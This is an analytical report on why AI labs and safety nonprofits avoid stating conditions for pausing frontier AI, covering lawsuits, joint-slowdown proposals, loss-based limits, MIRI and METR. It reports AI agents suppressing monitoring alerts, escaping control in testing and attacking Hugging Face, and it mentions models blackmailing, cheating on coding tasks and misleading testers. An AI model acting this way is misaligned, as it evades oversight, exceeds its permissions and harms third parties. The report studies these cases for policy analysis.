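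Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta also cites what OpenAI disclosed after the attack, including its announcement that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. The complaint also includes OpenAI's statement to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

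Other companies' lawyers could conclude that honest alignment research helps prosecutors. If a company had published a condition such as "we will stop if agents disable our monitoring", the October announcement would have been evidence that the condition had been met. But Bonta objects at least as strongly to silence. He says OpenAI stonewalled his investigation and answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Vinyas thought that if this was true, it was hard to believe the company's public statements about transparency were sincere.

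OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major lab has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the attack, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for reporting misaligned behaviour. The court has not yet tested either side's account.

Bonta wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the practices he objects to. California's unfair competition law also allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and courts may count each misled person as a separate violation. If a court counted 100,000 people, the penalties could reach $250 million, far more than SB 53 allows for a single breach. OpenAI's public assurances may therefore expose it to more risk than the framework it wrote for the regulator.

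### Warnings as evidence

Four days earlier, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in the same court. The nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new frontier models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), they rely on California's unfair competition law and call several practices unlawful, including developing superintelligence and AI that improves itself.

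Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the recent cyberattacks and then quotes industry leaders. Altman said in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, Amodei gave a 25% chance that things go very badly, and Musk compared AI development to summoning a demon. The complaint also cites a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity" and a warning in Anthropic's amended prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The nonprofits say that the defendants are, unfortunately, "not wrong".

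This argument is clever because a company that disputes the danger has to contradict its own chief executive, but it may not work. To win, the nonprofits have to show that developing these models is unlawful or unfair, and a frank opinion about a technology's future does not make it illegal. Courts are also wary of shutting down an industry when legislators have considered the same question and chosen lighter rules. As of the day after the filing, no defendant had responded and no judge had ruled.

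These quotations are probabilities, metaphors and general warnings, not stopping conditions. A company might make such statements because they seem to commit nobody to anything. But Altman made his remark before OpenAI existed, and it still appeared in a lawsuit eleven years later. If companies avoid precise conditions to give plaintiffs nothing to quote, the policy has failed, because plaintiffs can quote statements like these.

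The nonprofits also allege that the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent harm. If Anthropic had published a condition for stopping, it could have partly answered this allegation by telling the court which result would make it stop, who checks for it and when they last checked. Instead it can point to a promise to stop if it ever came to believe that safe AI was impossible. The nonprofits could fairly say that this promise only commits Anthropic to making a plan later.

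### A pessimism condition in court

What a pessimism condition did for its author in court would depend mainly on whether the company kept it.

| What happens | How a plaintiff could use it | How the company could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Test results never meet the condition | To show that the company foresaw the danger, or that its threshold was too lenient | To show that it had a standard and checked it |
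| They meet it, and the company stops | As an admission that the model was dangerous, if it has already done harm | To show that it kept its word |
| They meet it, and the company carries on | As written proof that it knew of the danger and broke its promise | Hardly at all |
| The two sides dispute whether they meet it | To argue that the company wrote the condition so that it could escape it | To argue that nobody can prove a breach |

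In the top row, the stopping rule adds little to the evidence a plaintiff already has. The companies have warned about catastrophe so often that a plaintiff could prove they foresaw it without the rule. California judges can let a jury consider a company's own safety rules as evidence of what reasonable care required, but breaking one does not automatically make the company negligent.

Most of the legal danger is in the third row, and a company can avoid it by stopping when its stated condition is met. So only a company that expects to carry on anyway can cite fear of lawsuits as a good reason for not stating a condition. It might carry on for a bad reason, such as money, or a good one, such as a false alarm. But if a company released a model after a failed test, a jury might have little patience with an explanation of why the test was wrong.

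A company worried about false alarms could include in the condition a way to show that an alarm was false. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alerts does this by letting staff allow an activity to continue if they can conclusively show that the alarm was false. A pessimism condition could halt training after a failed test and give outside researchers 30 days to decide whether the test was valid. If they cleared the model, their decision would be good evidence for the company, but the company would have to accept that they might not clear it.

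A condition's legal force depends on where the company states it as well as how it is worded. A condition in a framework under SB 53 would be binding until the company published a change and its reasons. Breaking a condition in a voluntary policy could still support a claim that the company misled the public, and breaking a spoken promise might too, if it was specific enough for people to rely on. A company could also wait until after an accident to adopt a condition, because California generally doesn't allow plaintiffs to use later precautions to prove that the company was at fault for that accident. That protection gives companies a slightly perverse reason to write their best rules after something has gone wrong, but it would not help a company that then broke the new condition.

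A company could reduce the commercial cost of a condition by getting its rivals to accept the same one, but such an agreement carries its own legal risk. Customers have sued over an alleged agreement between Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google to slow AI development, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

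## Industry calls for a joint slowdown

Between June and December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and more than a thousand of the industry's employees argued publicly for preparing a slowdown that would bind every leading developer. In the worked model, stopping cost a company $100 billion if its rivals carried on but only $5 billion if they stopped too. If the cost of stopping keeps developers vague about what evidence would justify it, they should be much more specific about a joint stop than about stopping alone.

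### What Anthropic said a pause would need

On 4 June Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and trains its own successor. Favaro and Clark reported that Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. They worried that the occasional misbehaviour of current models could compound as each generation built the next, until people lost control.

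Anthropic thought the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development while alignment research caught up. It expected to do so itself if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. This would require well-funded labs in several countries to agree to stop under the same conditions and to have a way to check on one another. Anthropic expected this to be harder than arms control, because training runs are easier to hide than missile silos and a company that secretly continued might take the lead.

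Anthropic added that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Specifying what lifts a pause is a useful addition to the five-part test, since a company may resist stopping if it can't see how it would start again. But Anthropic didn't propose any of the three. It promised to organise conversations about coordination, so it plainly knew they were missing.

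Anthropic gave much less attention to one lab pausing alone. It wrote that a lab could pause immediately, but that this would only change who was ahead and would not start the wider deliberation Anthropic wanted.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs as being in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by carrying on, whatever the other does. But Anthropic says it expects to slow down if the others do, which is closer to an assurance game, where the players mainly lack confidence in one another. Verification can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. In the worked model, a company that could cheat unnoticed would still save $5 billion by carrying on, but a company that expected to be caught and lose $10 billion would stop. Anthropic therefore had good reason to concentrate on verification, although inspectors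 would also need to know when the stop was supposed to begin.

### A statement that a thousand people could sign

*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement by employees of frontier AI companies, appeared on 28 July, about a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The signatories wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", and that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces most of the statement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

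The signatories did not ask any company to slow down yet. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) found their wording careful and slightly vague. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told her that the signatories he had spoken to didn't want a pause, though they were worried about where the technology was heading.

akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list made on the first day, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the 1,134, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. By 2 August there were 1,324 signatories, according to Willison (2026). Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed. They all signed as individuals, so the statement did not commit their employers to anything.

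Seventy first-day signatories added comments, which show how much disagreement the text had to accommodate. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the pace of development was dangerous yet. His colleague Elizabeth Edwards-Appell called the industry's course "insane and suicidal". Dawn Song, a vice-president at Meta, warned against "arbitrary thresholds that fail to capture true risk" and wanted rigorous measurements instead. Some of these people would probably not have signed if the statement had included any number.

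People could comment without anyone else's agreement, yet most of their comments were no more specific. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google gave perhaps the clearest reason, which was that people can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep behaving well when it matters. Until that changed, Dotiwalla wanted the option of a coordinated slowdown. Mathieu Lariviere of Meta thought that reducing the risks was "fundamentally a coordination problem, not a knowledge problem". These two comments come close to the two main explanations for vagueness.

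The companies themselves added little about what would trigger a slowdown. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote in his comment that the company wanted democratic processes, not individual labs, to decide the pace of progress. The next day, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow down, Axios reported. Anthropic had already said in June that it expected to join a verified slowdown.

### From pausing to pacing

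Amodei (2026) made a more detailed proposal in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the whole internet. He proposed that frontier companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked AI progress", with government help where the law made coordination difficult. Democratic governments should then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, he argued.

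Amodei also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, whatever its rivals did. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments and help assess the alignment of its models and training processes. This partly addresses the lack of a judge, but the evaluators' role is to verify and report, and Amodei did not give them the power to stop a training run.

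The proposed consequence had become milder since June, when Anthropic said it expected to "slow down or temporarily pause" if others did. In September Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, and in November he called even a pause infeasible and undesirable. He may have concluded that a pause was unrealistic and a slower pace was worth having. But the proposal became more detailed as it required less of the companies, which fits the incentive explanation.

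The White House soon produced its own joint promise. On 29 September six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies evidently did not discuss stopping, even though the accord had brought them together.

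### A speed limit for language models

The closest thing to a joint condition on alignment came from Pachocki (2026) at OpenAI, who proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November that developers compare their progress by how well their models predict text.

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.693, using natural logarithms. Its perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, would be 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Better models have lower loss and perplexity.

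Pachocki expected further transformative capabilities when the loss reached about 0.68 to 0.7, though he didn't know what they would be. He also expected the main methods of checking alignment to get worse. He therefore proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

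Under this proposal, developers would have to stop at the limit unless they had made progress on safety, so nobody would need to prove that a model was dangerous. But Pachocki did not set the first limit, and his milestone was only an example. Davidmanheim reports that several people quickly defended the post by explaining that it was not a specific proposal.

Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve, welcomed the idea of shared measures and named three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, summarises two problems Anthropic raised: labs would have an incentive to rely more on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and has its own alignment problems, and they could use the delay to find better ways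 of training. Lorica gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

Loss measures capability, not alignment. Developers measure it before they use reinforcement learning to train a model to be helpful and honest, so two models with the same loss could end up with very different aims. In the five-part test, loss can serve as the observable for a capability threshold. A pessimism condition would also need something like Pachocki's milestone and an agreed way to tell whether anyone had reached it.

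Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in the autumn, had offered three other measures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Oversight is the closest of these to alignment, but a well-supervised agent can still have goals its developers didn't intend.

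| Part | *When AI builds itself*, June | *Pacing the Frontier*, July | Pachocki's common limits, November | Loss, the measure Kaplan assessed, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observable | None | None | Perplexity and other measurements; a milestone in monitoring | A model's ability to predict text |
| Threshold | None | None | Left open | A number is possible, but only for capability |
| Judge | Needed, but not named | None | Not named | Loss does not settle this |
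| Date | None | None | None | Loss does not settle this |
| Consequence | Slow or pause if others verifiably do | None; a request for tools | Stay below the limit until the milestone | Loss does not settle this |

### Why there is still no alignment trigger

Naming a trigger for a joint stop should have been cheap for the companies. In the worked model, promising to stop alongside rivals has an expected cost of $1 billion. If a joint scheme had only a one in ten chance of ever existing, the expected cost of proposing its trigger in advance would fall to $0.1 billion. The companies still didn't propose one, so the cost of stopping while rivals continue cannot fully explain their vagueness.

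A numerical threshold proposed for every company might still be used against the one that proposed it. Suppose Anthropic had suggested that all labs stop when auditors miss more than 5 of 20 planted goals, and its own next model had then failed that test. Its staff would have asked why it was still training, and a plaintiff's lawyer might have asked the same. Anthropic would then have faced the commercial disadvantage of stopping alone, even though it had proposed a joint stop. It had particular reason to be careful because it had begun the process of listing its shares three days before the June essay appeared. But nobody involved has said that this fear is why no threshold was included. The companies also seem willing to accept some commercial risk, since they published the loss curves, and Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI's figures gave competitors a clearer picture of its position.

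The need for a text that many people could sign explains the July statement well, but not Anthropic's June essay, which had two authors, or the later pieces by Pachocki and Kaplan.

A better explanation for the missing threshold is that developers don't know what it should be, and an experiment in the June essay shows why. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents a problem that OpenAI's Superalignment researchers studied in 2023, which was how to get a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the performance gap. The agents closed 97%, using 800 cumulative hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. If OpenAI had made closing 90% of that gap its test of success, the agents would apparently have passed more than a year before the 2027 deadline. Yet their result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so passing the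 test would have wrongly suggested that the problem was solved.

It may be harder still to say when a pause should end. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, argued that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, or is likely to find out soon. If he is right, requiring such evidence might keep a pause in place for years, and a company that suspects this will hesitate to agree to conditions for starting one.

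The lack of an outside judge stems from competition and diplomacy rather than ignorance about alignment. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an outside organisation, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Competition therefore limits what an outside judge can show the public, even when a company gives it access. An international pause would also need a judge acceptable to both the United States and China, and finding one is a problem for diplomats more than for alignment researchers.

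### Shutting down to send a signal

The opposite proposal is for one leading company to shut down without waiting for the others. Governments have heard many warnings from AI companies and may suspect that some are advertising. A warning from a company that closed its business would be much harder to dismiss, because few companies would sacrifice so much to give a false one. Even a long pause would be credible evidence of danger if it was expensive enough.

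An official could learn much more from a shutdown than from a warning, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose the official puts the chance of serious danger at 10%. If companies would issue warnings 90% of the time when the danger is real and 60% of the time when it isn't, a warning raises the official's estimate only to about 14%. If a company would shut down 20% of the time when the danger is real and 1% of the time when it isn't, a shutdown raises the estimate to 69%. When Anthropic announced a six-week delay in November, its shares rose. This suggests the delay was a much weaker signal than a shutdown, since a company might accept a short delay for many reasons.

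The usual objection to a company shutting down is that rivals would take the lead. If the leaders are only a few months apart, losing one might delay the most capable models by at most a few months. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, so most of the benefit of a shutdown would have to come from persuading governments to act. The attempt to persuade them might fail, particularly if people thought the company was crying wolf, as Karnofsky feared they would if one company paused alone.

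The company would also lose its influence over the rest of the industry. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies then almost always became more interested in the practice. He believes this works best for a company in the lead. He runs a leading company, so this belief serves his interests, but a company that has closed can't compete for staff.

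An AI company's shutdown would be more persuasive if the company had published the condition for it beforehand. Otherwise, an official might blame money trouble or a quarrel among the founders. If the company closed because its models had failed a test it named a year earlier, the official would know what had gone wrong and could ask whether rival models had the same problem.

### Who benefits from a joint slowdown

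Some critics see the calls for a slowdown as self-serving. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Amodei was calling for restraint while Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. In *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, Nolan (2026) had noted similar timing in June, when the company was worth almost $1 trillion. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would suit the leader, and common rules could burden smaller competitors. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for alignment work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

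There are some good answers to the objection that a joint slowdown would serve the company in the lead. Employees of companies that were behind also signed the July statement, and Altman and Musk responded favourably to Amodei's proposal. If AI is speeding up AI research, the leader might expect its advantage to grow, and would then lose by slowing down. Anthropic also accepted outside evaluators before its rivals had to. And a proposal can be right even if it helps the person who makes it.

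But Karpf's main question was who should decide the pace, and being sincere does not settle that. Amodei's November essay partly answers it by proposing legislation that would include speed limits, testing and embedded evaluators. Until such a law exists, the companies can still influence which measures people adopt.

The debate over Pachocki's limits shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two labs' models predict the same 1,000 words equally well, with a total loss of 975. The loss per token would be 0.75 for a lab that divides the text into 1,300 tokens and 0.61 for one that divides it into 1,600. If the limit were 0.69, only the second lab would have to stop. Measuring loss per word would fix this, and OpenAI's defenders said the adjustment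 was easy. Davidmanheim replied that a good-faith proposal would not have left other people to explain why it needed adjusting.

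## Nonprofits: MIRI, METR and their funders

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small American nonprofit, concluded publicly that people would not solve alignment in time and changed its work as a result, which no AI company has done. MIRI has no model to sell, so it had little to lose by naming its evidence in advance. METR, which tests companies' models, doesn't sell any either, but it needs the companies' permission to do its work. If commercial cost keeps developers vague, we would expect both nonprofits to be more specific than they are.

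### Forecasts without consequences

Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and by about 2003 MIRI was working on alignment, as its chief executive recounts in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Bourgon, 2024).

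For several years MIRI published forecasts of its own progress. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) scores each research area from 1, for limited progress, to 5, for sizable progress, and lists the scores beside the predictions. For 2017, for example, MIRI had predicted a 1 for "robust delegation", the problem of building a capable agent that people can trust to act for them, but gave itself a 4. This was more than most AI companies have published about their alignment research. But MIRI's researchers graded their own work and attached no consequences to the scores, such as abandoning an area after two bad years.

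The scores also left out research that MIRI didn't expect to publish soon, which probably excluded its most important project. In 2017 it had begun looking for a new foundation for AI that would be transparent from the start, as an alternative to the trial-and-error training behind today's models. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, announced in *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) that it would keep most new results private by default. He feared that some insights might help others build more powerful AI, and he had found that researchers thought more freely in private. He wrote that MIRI had "long-term models of what sorts of short-term feats indicate progress", but he didn't publish them. He expected the secrecy to make fundraising harder, so MIRI wasn't being vague to attract funding.

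Soares also gave some support to the charitable explanation for vagueness. He thought that stating a problem precisely was a large part of solving it, and that MIRI was still confused about how to state the alignment problem.

In December 2020 Soares reported that the private project had "largely failed", according to MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020). He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work, partly because progress was too slow given how soon AGI might arrive. He didn't know whether MIRI had done the work badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was flawed. If a company's alignment programme failed, its leaders would face the same uncertainty and could always choose the charitable explanation.

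Soares's explanation amounts to a rule that researchers should give up on a line of research if it won't finish before AGI arrives. In a hypothetical case where they solve 3% of the problem a year and expect AGI in 15 years, they will have solved 45% of it by then and should look for a faster approach. Soares could have written this rule down in 2017, but to apply it he would have needed to know how much of the problem was left. He didn't announce a date for deciding whether to continue, which would have been easier.

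### Giving up on research

MIRI spent two more years looking for a better research plan before it turned to politics. In 2023 its main goal became an international halt to the development of smarter-than-human AI. Bourgon explained that MIRI had lost hope that a technical solution would arrive in time, but had gained hope that people would listen. GPT-4 was more capable than some MIRI staff had expected. An article by Yudkowsky calling for a moratorium was TIME's most visited page for a week, and the Senate majority leader opened a forum by asking each guest for their probability of doom.

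About half of the reason was therefore political. MIRI's leaders had been pessimistic about most alignment proposals for years, but they had kept doing research because a worldwide halt looked even less likely to work. An institution can apparently believe for a long time that alignment is too hard and act on that belief only when it finds a better option. A condition based only on the state of alignment research would not have accounted for this.

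MIRI candidly explained why it changed its mind, but it had never said beforehand which result, or lack of results, would make it stop.

Some researchers lost their jobs because of the change. In 2024 MIRI eliminated its Agent Foundations team, which studied the theory of how an intelligent system can reason about a world it is part of. When one member of the team, abramdemski (2024), posted *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, they had been out of work for over a month. A commenter on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) had drafted an open letter against the closure, then decided that the researchers would be better off outside "an org which was not hopeful about their work". In Bourgon's update, a member of MIRI's staff also disagreed with the change, because they thought research was still MIRI's greatest strength. They wanted MIRI to work out how regulators could use metrics, and that work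 might have produced some of the missing thresholds.

MIRI could also have lost its funding because of the change. It did not know how many of the donors who had supported its alignment research would pay for campaigning (MIRI 2024). In December 2025 it set out to raise $6 million and got $3.4 million, including a matching grant. Then Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (MIRI 2026) reports that MIRI's reserves roughly tripled.

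MIRI gave up fairly little by concluding that alignment was too hard. It is a small organisation that spent about $7.1 million in 2025, and it had other work to turn to. An AI company that reached the same conclusion would have to give up most of what it sells.

### What would end the halt

MIRI's current position is far blunter than any company's. MIRI (2025) quotes the central claim of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. The claim implies that better techniques or understanding could change the outcome, but it doesn't specify how much better they would need to be.

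In *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they don't require proof that AI is safe. A proof about a computer can fail because real hardware doesn't behave like the hardware in the proof. For example, attackers have changed protected memory by rapidly rewriting the cells on either side of it. Yudkowsky and Soares say they approve of justified risks and that AI is nowhere near being one, but they don't describe what evidence would make it one.

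MIRI's governance team has made the most detailed proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run that used more than 10^24 operations and require approval for runs above 10^22. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, Nvidia chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. These limits are strict; the team estimates that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the permitted maximum.

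Scher and colleagues say they set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. So it is possible to choose a threshold without knowing where the danger starts. This was easier for MIRI than it would be for a company, because MIRI would not lose revenue if the limit turned out to be too cautious.

They are much less exact about how the halt would end. It would last until people could develop superintelligence safely, which could take decades. One condition they suggest for lifting it is an "established consensus about the efficacy of ASI-alignment methods" (quoted in Finke, 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*), where ASI means artificial superintelligence. Outsiders could observe a consensus, but only after agreeing on whose opinions count and how much dissent to allow.

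This is normal for treaties. Finke examined agreements on nuclear weapons, warships, biological weapons and the environment, and found none that specified when its purpose would be fulfilled and the whole treaty would lapse. He also points out that a fixed expiry date is easy to verify but has little to do with whether AI has become safe, while a council of experts might judge the danger well but give governments more to dispute.

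Finke recommends that governments agree to a fixed period and set up a new organisation at its start. By the end of the period, the organisation would specify the conditions for developing AI safely. This would establish a judge and a date but leave the threshold until people know more. Not knowing the threshold is therefore a poor reason to omit the judge and the date.

Bourgon of MIRI acknowledged that regulators might struggle to tell when it had become safe to proceed. Soares proposed enhancing human intelligence or copying brains into computers instead, partly because success would be easier to recognise. That is an unusual response to the lack of a threshold, and the alternative is also a very hard research problem.

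### Can anything count against MIRI's view?

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that MIRI's Yudkowsky and Soares never make clear predictions in advance and always find that new evidence fits their theory. They say the pair treat a model's blackmail or cheating on a coding task as a sign of alien drives, but treat friendly behavior as weak evidence because the developer trained the model to seem friendly. They compare this to suspecting a colleague who brings in home-made cookies of planning to poison the office. Barnett and his co-authors founded Mechanize, an AI company, so they have their own interest in the debate.

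Treating the two kinds of evidence differently can be reasonable. Suppose, to use invented numbers, a misaligned model passes a test 90% of the time and an aligned one passes 99% of the time. Someone who began with a 50% estimate that a model was misaligned should lower it only to 48% if the model passes, but raise it to 91% if it fails. A long run of passes would add little if every developer trained its models to look good on the same kind of test. But someone who reasons this way should be willing to state the percentages before seeing the results. Yudkowsky and Soares haven't stated theirs, so critics can't tell whether their theory predicts the difference or they adjust it to fit the results.

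The disagreement is mainly about whether developers can learn how to align stronger AI by working on weaker AI. Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers can test their ideas only while an AI is too weak to overpower humanity, and that the ideas then have to work the first time on one that is strong enough. Barnett and colleagues reply that AI will pass through many intermediate stages in which, like a large company, it is hard to control but can't take over the world, and that developers can correct their mistakes along the way. If they are right, developers could use tests on intermediate systems to define a clear condition for judging alignment too hard. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, no test on a weaker system could justify much optimism, and better measurement would not solve the problem.

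The break-ins of 2026 make it harder to describe misbehaving AI as a rare curiosity, but they don't settle this question, because the agents seem to have been pursuing their tasks recklessly and Barnett and colleagues had already accepted that models might cheat in training. MIRI's conclusion also depends on more than alignment. Lawfare judged the book's thesis unproven because two other questions remain open: whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

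MIRI's staff have also defended vagueness about their own work. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, one told donors that it was important to keep "strategic and tactical flexibility", so that MIRI could try unusual things without justifying each one exhaustively. Anthropic makes a similar argument about its safety policy, so the preference for discretion does not seem to depend on having shareholders.

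### METR's neutrality

METR was part of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, until late 2023. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had previously worked at OpenAI. Donors fund its work, and in 2024 it received $17 million through the Audacious Project, a programme that brings philanthropists together. METR has said it does not accept payment from AI companies for evaluating their models, although it accepts free access and computing credits. A company therefore can't punish a harsh report by withholding a fee, but it can end METR's access to its models.

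METR needed OpenAI's records to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could publish in October 2026. Nobody has shown that METR softened a finding to keep its access.

A METR staff member has described its strategy as "boring and neutral and straightforward", and its aim as explaining, not persuading. METR wants to prevent a catastrophe from taking the world by surprise, and to have good advice ready if politicians become more willing to act. It also hopes to find problems that companies have missed, and to make companies more likely to publish their incidents.

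METR does use capability thresholds. When it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, for example, it asked whether the model could make AI researchers more than ten times as fast. It also considered whether a model might strategically mislead the people testing it, but gave no comparable number for that. It does not appear to have published any level of misalignment, or of overall risk, that it would call unacceptable.

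This restraint is defensible. How much risk the public should bear is a political question, and people who disagree about the answer may be more likely to believe a laboratory that only reports measurements. If METR announced a limit, each of its reports would also judge whether a company had exceeded it, and companies might stop volunteering to be evaluated. But in 2023 METR urged companies to adopt their own thresholds, with an escape clause, so it evidently thought thresholds were useful. Without deciding how much risk is acceptable, it could publish a narrower condition, such as which test results would make it report that it could no longer rule out sabotage by a model.

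METR sees more private evidence than almost any other outsider, and it still has no number for misalignment. This modestly supports the explanation that developers don't know what evidence would show that alignment is too hard. The support would be stronger if METR didn't need the companies' goodwill.

### Investors among the donors

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first funding round, announced in May 2021, and Moskovitz also invested. Tallinn is also the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supplied the $1.6 million matching grant for MIRI's fundraiser. Moskovitz is the main donor to Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that gave MIRI $4.38 million in 2020, about two-thirds of the donations MIRI received that year. His $10 million gift was about three-fifths of what MIRI raised between December 2025 and early 2026.

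Two of MIRI's most important backers have also invested in Anthropic, whose main business MIRI wants governments to halt. A halt would probably destroy much of the value of Anthropic's shares, but they funded MIRI anyway. This is good evidence that investors don't simply buy favourable conclusions. They could still influence nonprofits more subtly, for example by favouring groups that get on well with the companies, but that is conjecture.

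People also move between the nonprofits and the companies. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy before he joined Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president. Evan Hubinger, who said in September that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, was a MIRI researcher according to MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020). Someone who might want a job at a company, or has friends there, may hesitate to condemn it. That too is conjecture, and Hubinger's remark suggests that changing employers doesn't always make people more guarded.

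MIRI's reputation may make it harder for it to change its mind again. It has admitted to a serious mistake or failure twice, in about 2003 and in 2020, which is a better record than most. But few people had heard of the project it abandoned in 2020, whereas now it would have to disown a bestseller whose title states its conclusion.

A safety nonprofit also benefits if people think the problem is both serious and solvable, because donors won't fund work on a minor problem or a hopeless one. In its December 2025 appeal, MIRI said the default outcome was "lethal, but the situation is not hopeless". MIRI may well believe both claims, and no source shows that fundraising shaped its views. But Finke warns that once a halt was in place, somebody might work to prolong it after AI had become safe. An organisation devoted to the halt would be an obvious candidate, so it shouldn't decide when to lift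 the halt.

### A researcher who named his judges

Few individuals have said what would change their minds. Buck Shlegeris, who now runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, gave one of the fullest answers in 2019, when he worked at MIRI. He was asked what would persuade him that further work on AI safety was worth less than other things. Most of his answers involved the problem being solved or turning out to be less urgent, which is the opposite of evidence that alignment is too hard.

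Shlegeris said he would probably work on something else if he thought there was less than a 30% chance of AGI within 50 years. He found it much harder to say what would change his mind about alignment, and compared this to imagining what would persuade him that an operating system was secure. He would instead trust other people's judgement, and would stop working on alignment if Yudkowsky, Soares, Amodei and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano all thought it was solved.

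The table compares his answer with the conditions of the two nonprofits.

| Part | MIRI's proposed halt | METR's assessments | Shlegeris on alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observable | Computing power used in training; for lifting the halt, expert opinion | Dangerous abilities, and signs that a model misleads its testers | The opinions of people he respects |
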